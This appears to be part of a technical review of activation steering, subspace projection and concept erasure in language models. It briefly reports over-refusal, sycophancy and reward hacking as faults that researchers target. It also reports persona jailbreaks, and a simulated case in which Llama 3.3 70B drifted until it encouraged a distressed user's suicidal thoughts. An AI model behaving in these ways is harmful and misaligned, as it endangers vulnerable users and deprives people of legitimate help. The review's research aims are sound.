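| Gemma, utility | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Qwen, preference | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Qwen, utility | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

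The close fit to the original data is weak evidence, because the preference curve has nine adjustable constants and the utility curve has eight, or one fewer each if the positive and negative halves must meet at zero. The results on new questions are more informative. They are mostly good for steering vectors, particularly for utility, but sometimes very poor for direct weight changes, with an R² as low as −12 for preference in Qwen.

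Xu and colleagues never measure the manifold or any activation's distance from it. They estimate the constants from the outputs alone, so the results show that a formula of this shape describes the outputs, but not that a manifold is the cause. In some cases, a small push in either direction raised utility. Xu and colleagues suggest that the unsteered activation may not lie exactly on the manifold for utility. That may be true, but the model is hard to refute if the manifold's position can be chosen to fit the data. The measure of utility is also narrow, since a sensible review worded differently from both answers counts as a failure.

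### A rival explanation without a manifold

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a similar loss of performance without any manifold. In their simplified model, each context has its own vector, a single linear step turns it into scores for the next token, and training has made the predictions perfect. Steering with a difference in means then changes the probability of token z to

pₐ(z) ∝ p(z) e^(aM(z))

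where M(z) is the average log-probability of z in contexts with the concept, minus its average in contexts without it. The increase in prediction loss for small a is

½ a² · (average variance of M)

with the variance taken over the next tokens in each context. The loss has no term proportional to a, because it was at its minimum before the edit. At the bottom of a smooth valley, any small step leads uphill, and the height gained grows with the square of the step.

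A step off a circle also produces an error that grows as s²/2, so a measured loss that grows with the square of the steering strength can't show that activations are leaving a curved manifold. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered eleven language models, the loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero steering strength and levelled off at large strengths. Their theory predicts the U shape, and normalisation explains the levelling off.

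Some of this loss is also intended, since a model steered to sound joyful should predict ordinary web text less well even if its own writing remains coherent. Telling the explanations apart requires comparing edits that have the same length and the same effect on the concept but end at different measured distances from natural activations. If leaving the manifold causes damage, the edits that end farther away should cause more of it.

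### Steered activations that match no prompt

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, use the strictest possible definition of "off-distribution", under which an activation counts only if no prompt could produce it. They prove that steered activations meet this definition with probability 1.

A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context length, so there are finitely many prompts, and they produce finitely many activations. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space, so adding a random vector to one will almost surely not produce another, just as adding a random real number to 3 will almost surely not give a whole number.

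Real steering vectors aren't random, because researchers compute them from the model's own activations. The proof therefore treats the model's parameters Θ as the random quantity. For a steered prompt s and a candidate prompt s′, it considers the squared distance

g(Θ) = ‖ h(s′; Θ) − h(s; Θ) − v(Θ) ‖²

which is zero only if the two activations match. (This leaves out the effect of steering on earlier tokens, which the full proof includes.) If the activation functions are smooth enough, as tanh and the widely used GELU are, g is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of no volume. It is therefore enough to find one setting of the parameters where g isn't zero, and Mishra and colleagues construct such settings for each possible case.

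The theorem assumes that the model started from random parameters and trained for a finite number of steps. It also assumes that the steering vector comes from at least two prompts per group that vary somewhat in length and tokens. These conditions are mild. Even a vector designed to match another prompt's activation at one token will almost surely fail to match it at the next.

The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. An activation with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each has 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of about 4,000 tokens than possible activations, so some prompts must share an activation. Mishra and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't cover this rounding, though their experiments gave similar results in a model with numbers rounded to 4 bits.

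Another experiment tested whether prompts could be recovered from activations in three small models. The algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeps the one that produces a matching activation. It recovered the original prompt from natural activations every time, but failed at the first token for every steered one. When it chose the nearest match instead of requiring an exact one, it usually recovered the original prompt, even after strong steering. Steering had moved the activations away from the original prompt without bringing them close to another, at least among prompts of the same length.

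### Distance and direction

The theorem sets no minimum length for the steering vector. Even a push a million times weaker than usual gives an activation that matches no prompt, yet the output hardly changes. Moving the activation exactly along the circle would almost always give the same mismatch, because a finite set of activations covers almost none of a smooth curve drawn through it. Being off-distribution in this strict sense therefore can't explain why some edits damage the output and others don't. The explanation has to involve how far the activation moves and in which direction.

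Whether a distance counts as large depends on how much real activations vary in that direction. A gap of 0.10 is ordinary within the weekday circle's plane but could be large in a direction where real activations hardly vary.

Direction matters because later layers ignore some changes completely. If a layer begins by multiplying the activation by a matrix W, and Wδ = 0, then

W(h + δ) = Wh + Wδ = Wh

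and the edit δ has no effect on that layer, however long it is. Grant and colleagues class such changes as harmless for most purposes. They warn that an edit with no effect in one context can still change the output in another, so a test on one set of prompts may miss the damage. Activation plateaus are a milder case, since later layers reduce the effect of small pushes without ignoring them entirely.

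Distance from natural activations is by itself a poor guide to one kind of harm, in which an edit succeeds by activating a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added such pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Like unit 3 in the small example, the pathways were inactive on all the test prompts but could become active after an edit. Liu and Chen switched them off to find which successful edits depended on them, then checked whether those edits had moved activations further from natural ones.

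Liu and Chen scored each distance measure by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen edit that used a hidden pathway above one that didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. Distance to the nearest natural activation never scored above 0.62. For edits that changed "he" to "she" or the reverse, it scored below 0.5 in every model, so the edits that used hidden pathways tended to be closer to natural activations than those that didn't. They suggest that a small push can be enough to trigger a hidden pathway, while changing the answer through the model's ordinary mechanism often takes a larger one. Tests based on the activity of later layers worked better.

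In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. These edits included steering with a difference in means at up to five times its natural length. The check can miss unusual combinations of neurons that each stay within their normal range, and it detected almost none of the ones Liu and Chen planted. They also studied choices between two answers, such as "is" and "are", where the harm is a right answer for the wrong reason. Distance may be a better predictor of other harms, such as incoherent text.

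## Experiments that project activations onto or away from a context subspace

Removing a concept's estimated subspace from a model's activations often leaves much of the concept behind. A simpler explanation than curvature is usually that the subspace misses part of the concept or includes something else the model needs. Projection works better when it removes only a few well-chosen directions, or when it changes only activations that have left their normal range.

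### Removing the language of a maths problem

Punglia and colleagues tested a proposal for improving models' multilingual maths. If a model solves problems in a form that all languages share, then differences between languages in its middle layers may be noise, and removing them might help. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, using 7,500 competition problems in English and in ten machine translations. They then estimated a language subspace at every layer of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

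One method, MEAN-SVD, averages the activations for each language and finds the directions along which the eleven averages differ most. The rank, or number of directions kept, can't exceed ten. The other method, DIFFPCA, allows higher ranks. It subtracts the average of a problem's eleven activations from each of them, scales every difference to length 1, and runs PCA on the results.

To see how much of the change between languages a subspace captures, they took the difference v between the activations for one problem in two languages and calculated

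‖Uᵀv‖² / ‖v‖²

On MGSM, a separate set of 250 school-level problems, ten MEAN-SVD directions captured only 24% to 45% at the middle layer where capture was lowest. Ten ordinary PCA directions, computed without language labels, captured slightly more in two of the four models. Raising the rank of DIFFPCA from 10 to 100 in Qwen2.5 7B increased capture from 48% to 74% on held-out competition problems.

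Punglia and colleagues then removed the ten MEAN-SVD directions completely and tried to identify the language from what remained. They trained one linear probe on the unedited activations and another on the edited ones. The table shows both probes' accuracy on the edited activations. Random guessing would be right about 9% of the time.

| Model | Probe trained before removal | Probe trained after removal |
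|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.3% | 100% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 94.6% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1 9B | 33.7% | 100% |

Retrained probes stayed above 99.7% accuracy at every layer, rank and strength. This is unsurprising for partial removal, because a new probe can compensate by changing its weights. If removal at half strength turns a coordinate of 4 into 2, the probe can double its weight on that coordinate and give the same answer. The retrained probes' accuracy after full removal shows that the language was also readable outside the subspace. The old probes' failure is weaker evidence about the subspace, because removing ordinary PCA directions lowered their accuracy about as much.

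### What linear erasure guarantees

The theorem in *LEACE* specifies when a linear probe must fail. If every group has the same average activation, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the activation. This holds for any convex loss, which includes the cross-entropy that researchers normally use to train probes. *LEACE* also gives the smallest edit that makes the averages equal:

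h → h − Σ^(1/2) P (Σ^(1/2))⁺ (h − m)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and the superscript + marks a pseudoinverse, which undoes a matrix as far as possible. The formula rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the directions in which the group averages differ (the projection P), and undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a concept with two values has at most one direction to remove.

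*LEACE* can miss information encoded on a circle. Suppose January is at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1), and the concept to erase is whether a month has extreme weather (January and July) or mild weather (April and October). Both groups average to the centre, so *LEACE* changes nothing. But the square of the first coordinate is 1 for the extreme months and 0 for the mild ones, so a nonlinear classifier can separate them perfectly. Rotating the circle by 45 degrees turns this into the XOR problem, in which the answer depends on whether the two coordinates have the same sign.

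The result depends on the labels. If each of the four months has its own label, the group averages are the four points themselves, and *LEACE* removes the whole plane. Curvature alone therefore doesn't protect a feature from linear erasure, but a curved feature does survive when the labels group together points from opposite sides of the curve.

This helps to explain why probes could still detect language in the experiment by Punglia and colleagues, who labelled all eleven languages separately. Removing all ten MEAN-SVD directions makes the eleven language averages identical on the problems used to estimate the subspace, so by the theorem a linear probe could learn nothing from those problems. But the researchers trained and tested their probes on MGSM, which has different problems and translations. The language averages on MGSM must still have differed in other directions. The subspace was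 therefore too specific to one set of texts, much as subspaces estimated for one kind of entity work poorly for another.

The guarantee can also fail within part of the data. Suppose one group has the higher average in maths texts and the lower average in legal texts, and the differences cancel overall. *LEACE* would again change nothing, but a probe trained only on maths texts would succeed. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore also considers a stricter condition that must hold separately for each value of the task label.

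### Protection against nonlinear classifiers

An erasure method can even make a concept easier for a nonlinear classifier to find. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* describes a version that uses the true label of each activation at the time of the edit. For a concept with two values, it subtracts the group's average and adds the overall average. Take six activations with one coordinate each:

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
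|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0, 0, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 3.5 |
| Group B | 0, 3, 3 | −0.5, 2.5, 2.5 |

Before the edit, no classifier can label more than four of the six values correctly, because 0 and 3 appear in both groups. Afterwards, both groups average 1.5 but share no values, so a nonlinear classifier can label all six correctly. EleutherAI warns against training deep networks on activations edited this way.

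The example also shows that the linear guarantee applies to loss but not to accuracy. A threshold at 1.5 still classifies four of the six edited points correctly, even though a linear probe trained with cross-entropy would learn to make the same prediction for all six.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tries to provide a guarantee against nonlinear classifiers too. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses activations and reconstructs them, and proves that two properties of the network are enough to hide a concept from any classifier. The proof covers the full data distribution, so it doesn't ensure that training on a finite sample will achieve these properties. In one test, the method removed gender from the activations of BERT, an older Google language model, while preserving information about a person's profession. The paper reports that it balanced these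 goals better than earlier methods, including ones that had access to the profession labels.

If gender and profession are correlated, a classifier that can read the profession can use it to guess the gender, so hiding gender completely requires losing some information about profession, however well the method handles curves. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) studies this tradeoff when a concept is hidden from nonlinear classifiers. Reading a profession from an edited activation is an easier test than having a language model generate text from it.

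### Higher accuracy in the wrong language

Punglia and colleagues tested how editing the language component of activations affects the answers Qwen2.5 7B writes. Their standard edit weakened this component by 30% in layers 10 to 19 and strengthened it by 30% in layers 20 to 27, where the model prepares its output. They edited only the prompt's activations. They tried 37 combinations of subspace, rank, strength and type of edit, and measured how often the answer was correct, how often it was in the problem's language, and how often it was both.

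| Edit | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Ten MEAN-SVD directions, half the standard strength | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| One MEAN-SVD direction, standard strength | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The edit with the highest accuracy put almost a fifth of the answers in the wrong language. Twelve of the 37 combinations improved accuracy, but only three improved the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language. The best of these, which used a single direction, gained 1.6 percentage points. The researchers chose and tested it on the same problems, so the gain needs confirmation.

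They then produced the same trade-off without editing activations, by replacing the worked examples and the answer cue with English or Chinese versions while leaving each problem in its original language. In Qwen2.5, English examples raised accuracy by 1.8 points and lowered the share of answers in the right language by 65 points, while Chinese examples raised accuracy by 3.4 points and lowered that share by 95 points. In one run of GLM-Z1, English examples reduced the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language from 70% to 15%, but adding an explicit instruction to use the original language brought it back to 72%.

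Ordinary prompts produce activations within the model's natural distribution, so this trade-off can occur without leaving that distribution. The projection may produce it through a different mechanism, but plausibly the ten directions include some that the model uses to choose its output language. That would mean that the features are entangled or that the rank is too high for the purpose. The choice of layers could also matter, because the edit covers the middle layers, where the subspace captures the least. The experiments can't settle this because they always changed the middle and upper layers together.

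The results don't refute the earlier study that proposed the method. In that study, Zhao and colleagues tuned the strengths separately for each language and reported gains in both accuracy and language fidelity.

### Removing three or four dimensions from BERT

Removing a subspace can be very selective if the subspace is small and contains the right information. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, looked for the smallest subspace of BERT's 768-dimensional activations from which a small nonlinear network could distinguish types of noun, such as singular and plural, and did the same for verb forms. Four dimensions were enough for nouns and three for verbs.

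They then hid the subject or the verb in sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay" and had BERT fill the gap. Removing the noun subspace from the last layer made BERT worse at choosing between "author" and "authors", but hardly affected its choice between "is" and "are". Removing the verb subspace made it worse at choosing the verb, but hardly affected its choice of noun. The removals had little effect on which part of speech BERT predicted. The probability it gave to nouns in the subject position fell from 0.85 to 0.82 without the noun subspace, and the probability it gave to verbs in the verb position fell from 0.54 to 0.50 without the verb subspace.

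Linear classifiers generally did slightly worse than nonlinear networks at reading grammar from BERT, so the arrangement of activations inside these subspaces may not be entirely linear. Removing a whole subspace deletes any arrangement inside it, whether curved or flat. Hernandez and Andreas also edited only one word's activation in the last layer, so there were no later layers that could process it incorrectly.

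### Subspaces that predict behaviour without controlling it

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, also intervened at the end of the model, just before the matrix that turns the activation into token scores. They targeted three faults: refusing harmless requests, calling tools unnecessarily, and giving in to a user's false claims. For each prompt, they compared the activations for a good answer and a bad one. The main directions of variation among these differences, the columns of V, gave a subspace for the edit

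h → h − αVVᵀh

Setting α = 1 removes the component completely, and α above 1 reverses it. The researchers chose α and the rank using separate development questions.

In Qwen3 4B, the researchers compared the subspace from the paired answers with random subspaces of the same rank. Linear probes on the random subspaces predicted the model's behaviour increasingly well as the rank grew. But editing along those subspaces had almost no effect on behaviour, even after the researchers scaled the edits so that the token scores changed by the same overall amount. Only editing along the subspace from the paired answers consistently improved performance.

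A weak signal is enough for a probe but not for an edit, as was also true of directions borrowed from another kind of entity. The random subspaces contained the wrong directions, which explains the failure without assuming that the representation is curved.

Edits with the right subspace improved accuracy in all nine combinations of model and task. In Qwen3 4B, unnecessary tool calls fell from 97.8% to 52.9%, and the share of correct decisions about tools rose from 57.0% to 66.1%. On two tests of general ability, four of six scores changed by at most 1.1 points. The edit meant to make the model give in less to false claims lowered its score on a maths test by 5.2 points but raised its score on a science test by 3.8.

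Projection works very well in these experiments, but they provide little evidence about curvature. If no layers follow the projection, none can process an off-distribution activation incorrectly, although any unusual tokens the model writes do become part of its next input.

### Conceptual subspaces and the choice of rank

Editing activations in the middle of a model is a harder test. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B examples that paired descriptions with words, such as "dried grape" with "raisin", followed by a new description. They looked for a subspace in which the concepts have the same arrangement across the middle and late layers. The subspace they found had 1,180 of the model's 8,192 dimensions.

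Removing this subspace at the last token reduced the log-probability of the correct word by slightly more than 1 at the most sensitive layers, which cuts its probability to about a third. Keeping only the subspace preserved nearly the original performance at most layers, although it discarded about 7,000 dimensions. This is surprising because keeping only a subspace is usually far more drastic than removing it. One likely reason is that the subspace is large and fitted to this task. Another is that later layers can still attend to the earlier tokens, which the edit left intact.

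Xu and colleagues also patched the subspace from a normal prompt into a prompt with the wrong description. At the best layer, this recovered 98% of the lost log-probability. When the examples were wrong instead, patching recovered up to 88% if the words were wrong and up to 91% if their descriptions were wrong.

When the experiments were repeated with ranks from 64 to 2,048, patching restored more of the answer and removal did more damage as the rank increased. Removing random subspaces had little effect even at rank 2,048, a quarter of the model's dimensions, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the damage. But at that rank, the arrangement of concepts was much less consistent across prompts with different examples. The additional directions therefore helped with the task but also carried information specific to each prompt.

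This makes it hard to distinguish a wrong choice of rank from entangled features. A low-rank subspace leaves out information the model uses, and a high-rank subspace includes information tied to one context. The pattern is also weaker in small models. In Qwen2.5 3B, random subspaces often had effects as large as the estimated subspace, so the model may not concentrate the concept in any subspace of this kind.

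### Measured distance from natural activations

Few of these explanations involve the manifold, but Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Manifold Departure*, blame it directly. They studied models that answer questions about images, which can describe objects that aren't there because text has taught them what to expect. A method called VCD tries to reduce this by comparing the activation for the real image with that for a distorted one:

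h → h + ρ(h − h_distorted)

Zhuang and colleagues calculated each edited activation's average distance to its nearest neighbours among normal activations. The distance grew with ρ and eventually passed a threshold that few normal activations exceed. The table shows LLaVA v1.5 7B's accuracy on questions about whether an object is present in an image, where the object is random, common, or likely to appear alongside what the image shows.

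| Method | Random | Common | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 88.9% | 86.2% | 80.2% |
| VCD | 87.6% | 84.2% | 78.6% |
| ICD | 89.5% | 87.5% | 82.7% |
| Adaptive projection | 90.6% | 88.1% | 84.6% |

VCD moved activations away from normal ones and reduced accuracy, but this doesn't show that the distance caused the loss. ICD, which Zhuang and colleagues describe as the same general type of linear suppression, improved accuracy in every column. In a newer model, Qwen3-VL 8B, VCD raised accuracy on the likely objects from 80.0% to 81.4%.

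Their own method, adaptive projection, removes a varying share β of the component in a subspace estimated from the text expectations:

h → h − βVVᵀh

The share grows with the model's uncertainty about the next token and with one minus the cosine between h and VVᵀh. The paper interprets a low cosine as a mismatch with the expectations. But the cosine between an activation and its own projection is ‖Vᵀh‖/‖h‖, so it measures how much of the activation lies in the subspace and does not directly compare the activation with the image. Accuracy does improve, but the gain could come from removing less of a better-chosen component, whether or not the activations stay closer to a manifold.

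### Clamping a projection to its normal range

A more cautious edit changes a coordinate only when its value is unusual. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which uses such edits against models that exploit flaws in how a task is scored, gives formulas for an upper and a lower limit τ on the projection along a direction v of length 1:

cap: h → h − max(0, vᵀh − τ)v

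floor: h → h + max(0, τ − vᵀh)v

Suppose that the projection is normally at least 20 and averages 24. The edits then have these effects on a low value and an ordinary one:

| Edit | 14 becomes | 25 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Add 6v | 20 | 31 |
| Remove the direction, keeping the mean | 24 | 24 |
| Floor at 20 | 20 | 25 |

Only the floor leaves the ordinary activation alone.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied this idea to personas in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had the models play 275 characters, averaged the activations for each, and subtracted the overall character average from the average for the models' default assistant persona. Projecting activations onto the resulting direction measures how close a model is to its default persona. The projection tended to drift away from the assistant end when users were emotionally vulnerable or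 pressed the model to reflect on its own workings. Steering activations linearly further from that end made the models more likely to adopt other identities, and strong steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

Clamping the projection to its normal range reduced the rate of harmful or bizarre responses, and Lu and colleagues report no loss of capability. It also helped against jailbreaks that assign the model a persona to get around its safety training. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts, and clamping mitigated this.

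Clamping doesn't change activations that are already within the range, as most are, and moves the others only as far as the limit. It also preserves everything perpendicular to the axis, which matters because the main persona directions account for only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations on ordinary responses. But keeping one coordinate within its natural range doesn't guarantee a natural activation. For example, the centre of the weekday circle is within the natural range of both coordinates but is not on the circle.

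Restoring the projection doesn't always restore the behaviour either. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined how Qwen 3 32B's persona drifts during long coding sessions, and tried to reverse the drift by adding increasing amounts of the same axis at layer 32. The projection moved back towards its usual value, but the rating of the model's behaviour fell slightly. The test used ordinary linear steering instead of clamping, at one layer and only three strengths. The layer may have been wrong, or the axis may accompany this kind of drift without causing it.

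## Experiments that compare straight and curved steering paths

When a concept has a known order, as weekdays and ages do, steering along a fitted curve changes a model's answers more smoothly than steering in a straight line. Both paths start and end at the same values, so the difference appears between them. For open-ended behaviour, such as rudeness or power-seeking, curved methods sometimes work better, but the experiments so far don't establish that curvature is the reason.

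### Two routes from one answer to another

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, the study behind the smooth transitions that Goodfire described, compares straight and curved steering paths on four kinds of question. Llama 3.1 8B had to work out a day, month, letter or age, such as Bob's age if Alice is 7 and Bob is 5 years older. The researchers used PCA to reduce the last-token activations in layer 28 to 64 dimensions. They averaged the reduced activations over all questions with the same answer to get a centroid for each answer, then fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve that here passes exactly through every centroid.

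They then moved the activation from one centroid to another in 50 steps. If c_A and c_B are the two centroids, and u_A and u_B are their positions along the curve s, the paths are

straight: h(t) = (1 − t)c_A + tc_B

curved: h(t) = s( (1 − t)u_A + tu_B )

with t running from 0 to 1. On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. On straight paths, it jumped between answers that aren't neighbours. Near the midpoint, tokens unrelated to the task sometimes had more probability in total than any single answer.

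To measure how unnatural the outputs were, the researchers fitted a second curve, this time to the model's ordinary outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for all other tokens together. The distance between a steered output p and a natural output q is

D = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is zero if the two are identical and grows as they overlap less. The table gives the distance to the nearest point on the output curve, added up over the 50 steps.

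| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved path did better in every task, by a factor of 2.8 on average. But the weekday totals are small for 50 steps. If the model splits its probability evenly between Monday and Thursday, and the nearest natural output puts all of it on one of them, D is −log √0.5, or about 0.35. The straight path's total of 0.93 equals fewer than three such steps. The model must therefore give nearly natural answers along most of the straight path and switch abruptly between them. In the age task, the average is 0.27 per step, so the outputs are unnatural along much more of the path.

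"Natural" here means typical of questions with one right answer. After a sentence that leaves the day open, an even split between Monday and Thursday would be a sensible output. Gupta and colleagues found that such sentences move activations towards the centre of the weekday ring instead of around it. An activation inside the ring can therefore be unnatural for an addition question but ordinary elsewhere. The stretch of curve between Monday and Tuesday, however, comes from the spline, since no question has an answer between those two days.

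### What the shared endpoints leave open

A straight path is enough to change the answer from Monday to Thursday, because it reaches the endpoint. The experiment therefore concerns partial changes. It doesn't cover steering past the endpoint, which researchers often do when they use large steering strengths.

The two methods differ in more than the shape of the path. The straight method replaced the whole activation with a mixture of two averages, which discarded everything specific to the prompt. The curved method changed only the 64 PCA coordinates and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, so the endpoints are the same only within that 64-dimensional subspace. A fairer comparison would use a straight path inside the subspace and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. The skipped days are probably due to the path, since a straight line from Monday to Thursday would miss Tuesday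 and Wednesday even inside the subspace. But some of the difference in the totals could come from the discarded information.

The curve also lies inside a flat subspace. For weekdays, that subspace has at most six dimensions, because every point on the spline is a weighted sum of the seven centroids, with weights that add up to 1. Steering along the curve therefore combines several linear steering vectors in proportions that change along the way. The result is a reason to choose positions within the subspace carefully, but it isn't evidence against projecting onto the subspace.

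The choice of layer matters too, since edits as late as layer 28 can produce smooth transitions whether the model represents the week as a continuous ring or as seven separate states. Gupta and colleagues found that even edits that followed the curve changed the output in steps when made in early layers.

### From outputs back to activations

The researchers also ran the test in reverse. They picked a path along the curve of natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started with a straight line between the two centroids and adjusted ten control points until the model's outputs matched the target path. The objective did not include the activation curve, so nothing forced the solution to follow it.

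They then measured how closely the solution followed the activation curve, using an R² that equals 1 when every point lies on it.

| Task | Path found from outputs | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The search therefore bent a straight line towards the curve without information about the curve's location. This result is better evidence than the forward test because it doesn't depend on how the two steering methods treat the rest of the activation.

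But the agreement is partial, especially for ages, and the score ignores movement in directions where the activation curve barely extends. In three of the tasks, the researchers also added a small penalty on activations of unusual length, to keep the search away from what they call a "high-norm shortcut basin". Activations far from the curve can evidently produce similar outputs.

The path would also bend this way if the days were seven separate states. To make Tuesday the most probable answer on the way from Monday to Thursday, the search has to raise Tuesday's score, which it can do by moving the activation near Tuesday's centroid. The reverse test supports passing close to the intermediate values, but it doesn't establish that the activations between those values are meaningful.

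The researchers draw the stronger conclusion that activations and outputs share one geometry. They found that distances along the activation curve were almost proportional to distances along the output curve, with correlations from 0.89 for months to 0.999 for letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less well with distances along the output curve, at 0.36 to 0.89. However, any two curves that visit the same values in the same order, at fairly even intervals, will have nearly proportional lengths. Straight-line distances between outputs would also correlate poorly with distances along the output curve, because they can't exceed 1 in the units the researchers use. In a straight line, the outputs for ages 20 and 30 may be almost as far apart as those for 20 and 90. Comparing straight-line distances in both spaces would be a fairer test.

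### Grids, uncertainty and a moving car

The weekday results could depend on a sequence the model learned in training. To rule this out, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* also uses a 5 × 5 grid of unrelated words. The model saw a random walk of 2,048 words between neighbouring positions and had to infer the grid. The paper fits a curved surface to the activations, using the true grid coordinates. Steering along one coordinate of the surface moved the predicted position in that direction and hardly changed the other coordinate, while steering along straight paths again made the prediction jump between the endpoints. A 9 × 9 cylinder gave similar results. Since the words aren't arranged this way in ordinary text, word statistics from training can't be the only source of these surfaces.

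Another experiment asked Llama 3.1 70B to name the day up to 20 days ahead. The model was less certain for longer intervals. The researchers averaged the activations separately for intervals of 1 to 5, 6 to 10, 11 to 15 and 16 to 20 days, and each group formed a circle. Steering around any of the first three circles still moved the output through the days in order, with more uncertainty in each successive circle. Position on the circle and degree of certainty therefore seem to be separate quantities, as in the cone that Engels and colleagues saw in GPT-2.

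The most direct demonstration comes from a small network that predicts the next frame in a video of a car in a valley. Halfway along a straight path between the activations for two positions, the network predicted a frame with a blurred or ambiguously placed car. Along the curved path, the car moved steadily up the hill. The difference is visible in the frames without fitting a curve to natural outputs. The activation curve also folds back on itself, so distant positions can have similar activations. A straight line between two activations is then a very poor guide to the positions between them.

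### Changing a mean without changing the spread

*The Shape of Beliefs* uses a task in which the correct output is known more precisely. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B a long list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as 533, 460 and 689. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The researchers can therefore compare the mean and standard deviation of the model's output with the true values.

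In one experiment, researchers collected a model's activations for distributions with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100. The centroids of the activations for each mean formed a curve. The researchers then tried to move the model's mean from 300 to 500 along a straight line, by adding half the difference between the centroids for 300 and 700. By the time the output's mean reached 500, its standard deviation had grown well beyond 100. Steering along a spline through the centroids kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

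A little algebra shows that the task itself doesn't require this curve. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-probability of the number x is

−(x − μ)² / (2σ²) + constant

The average of the log-probabilities for μ = 300 and μ = 700 is

−(x − 500)² / (2σ²) + constant

which is a normal distribution with mean 500 and the original spread. The experiment edited activations in the last layer, where only rescaling and a linear step remain. If the model's scores had followed the normal formula exactly, straight steering would have worked. Nor can the rescaling explain the wider spread. The midpoint of two equally long activations is shorter than either, so rescaling enlarges it, which stretches the differences between scores and would make the distribution narrower.

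The model's scores must therefore differ from the formula, probably for numbers far from the mean, where the probabilities are tiny. The curvature is real and affects the output directly, since there are no later layers that could process an unusual activation incorrectly. But it reflects how this model approximates a normal distribution, so we can't infer that every continuous quantity needs a curve.

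A wide output isn't always unnatural, because the model can produce one without steering. When the list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's own distribution widened for about 300 tokens before it settled. Straight steering produced a spread the researchers didn't want because it used distant centroids to reach a value between them. As with weekdays, a researcher who already had the centroid for 500 could have steered straight to it.

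The researchers also tried steering with the vectors of linear probes trained to recognise particular means. These probes were up to 99% accurate, but a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 worked less and less well on pairs of higher means. Steering along the difference between the probe vectors for 300 and 700 again changed the spread. Interpolating smoothly between neighbouring probes worked better, but only for means between about 300 and 500. Even in this controlled task, following a curve helps only if the curve describes well what the output depends on.

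### Curveball steering

A trait such as power-seeking has no calendar or number line along which to fit a spline. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, instead learn a curved set of coordinates from activations for responses with and without the trait. Their method rests on kernel PCA, which applies PCA to products of coordinates as well as to the coordinates themselves. It does this without writing out all the products, by comparing every two activations x and y with the formula

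k(x, y) = (xᵀy + c)^p

where p is usually 2 or 3 and c is a constant. With p = 1, the method reduces to ordinary PCA.

The example of months on a circle, where *LEACE* fails, also shows why products of coordinates help. The months with extreme weather, January (1, 0) and July (−1, 0), have the same average as the mild months, so a difference in means gives no direction for steering. But the squared coordinates average (1, 0) for the extreme months and (0, 1) for the mild ones, and the difference between these averages gives a direction from one group to the other.

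Curveball steering has four steps:

1. Convert the current activation h into about 20 kernel PCA coordinates, φ(h).
2. Add αẑ, where ẑ is a vector of length 1 pointing from the average of the group without the trait to the average of the group with it, and α is the strength.
3. Convert the result back into an activation with an approximate inverse, ψ.
4. Add back whatever part of the original activation the first conversion lost.

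Together, these steps give

h → h + ψ( φ(h) + αẑ ) − ψ( φ(h) )

The same α moves different activations in different directions and by different amounts, whereas linear steering moves them all alike.

The third step has to be approximate. In the example, moving January towards the mild group changes its squares from (1, 0) to (0, 1) but leaves its coordinates at (1, 0). No point has a first coordinate of 1 and a first square of 0, so the method can only find an activation that roughly fits. Following a straight line in kernel space therefore doesn't guarantee an activation near natural ones.

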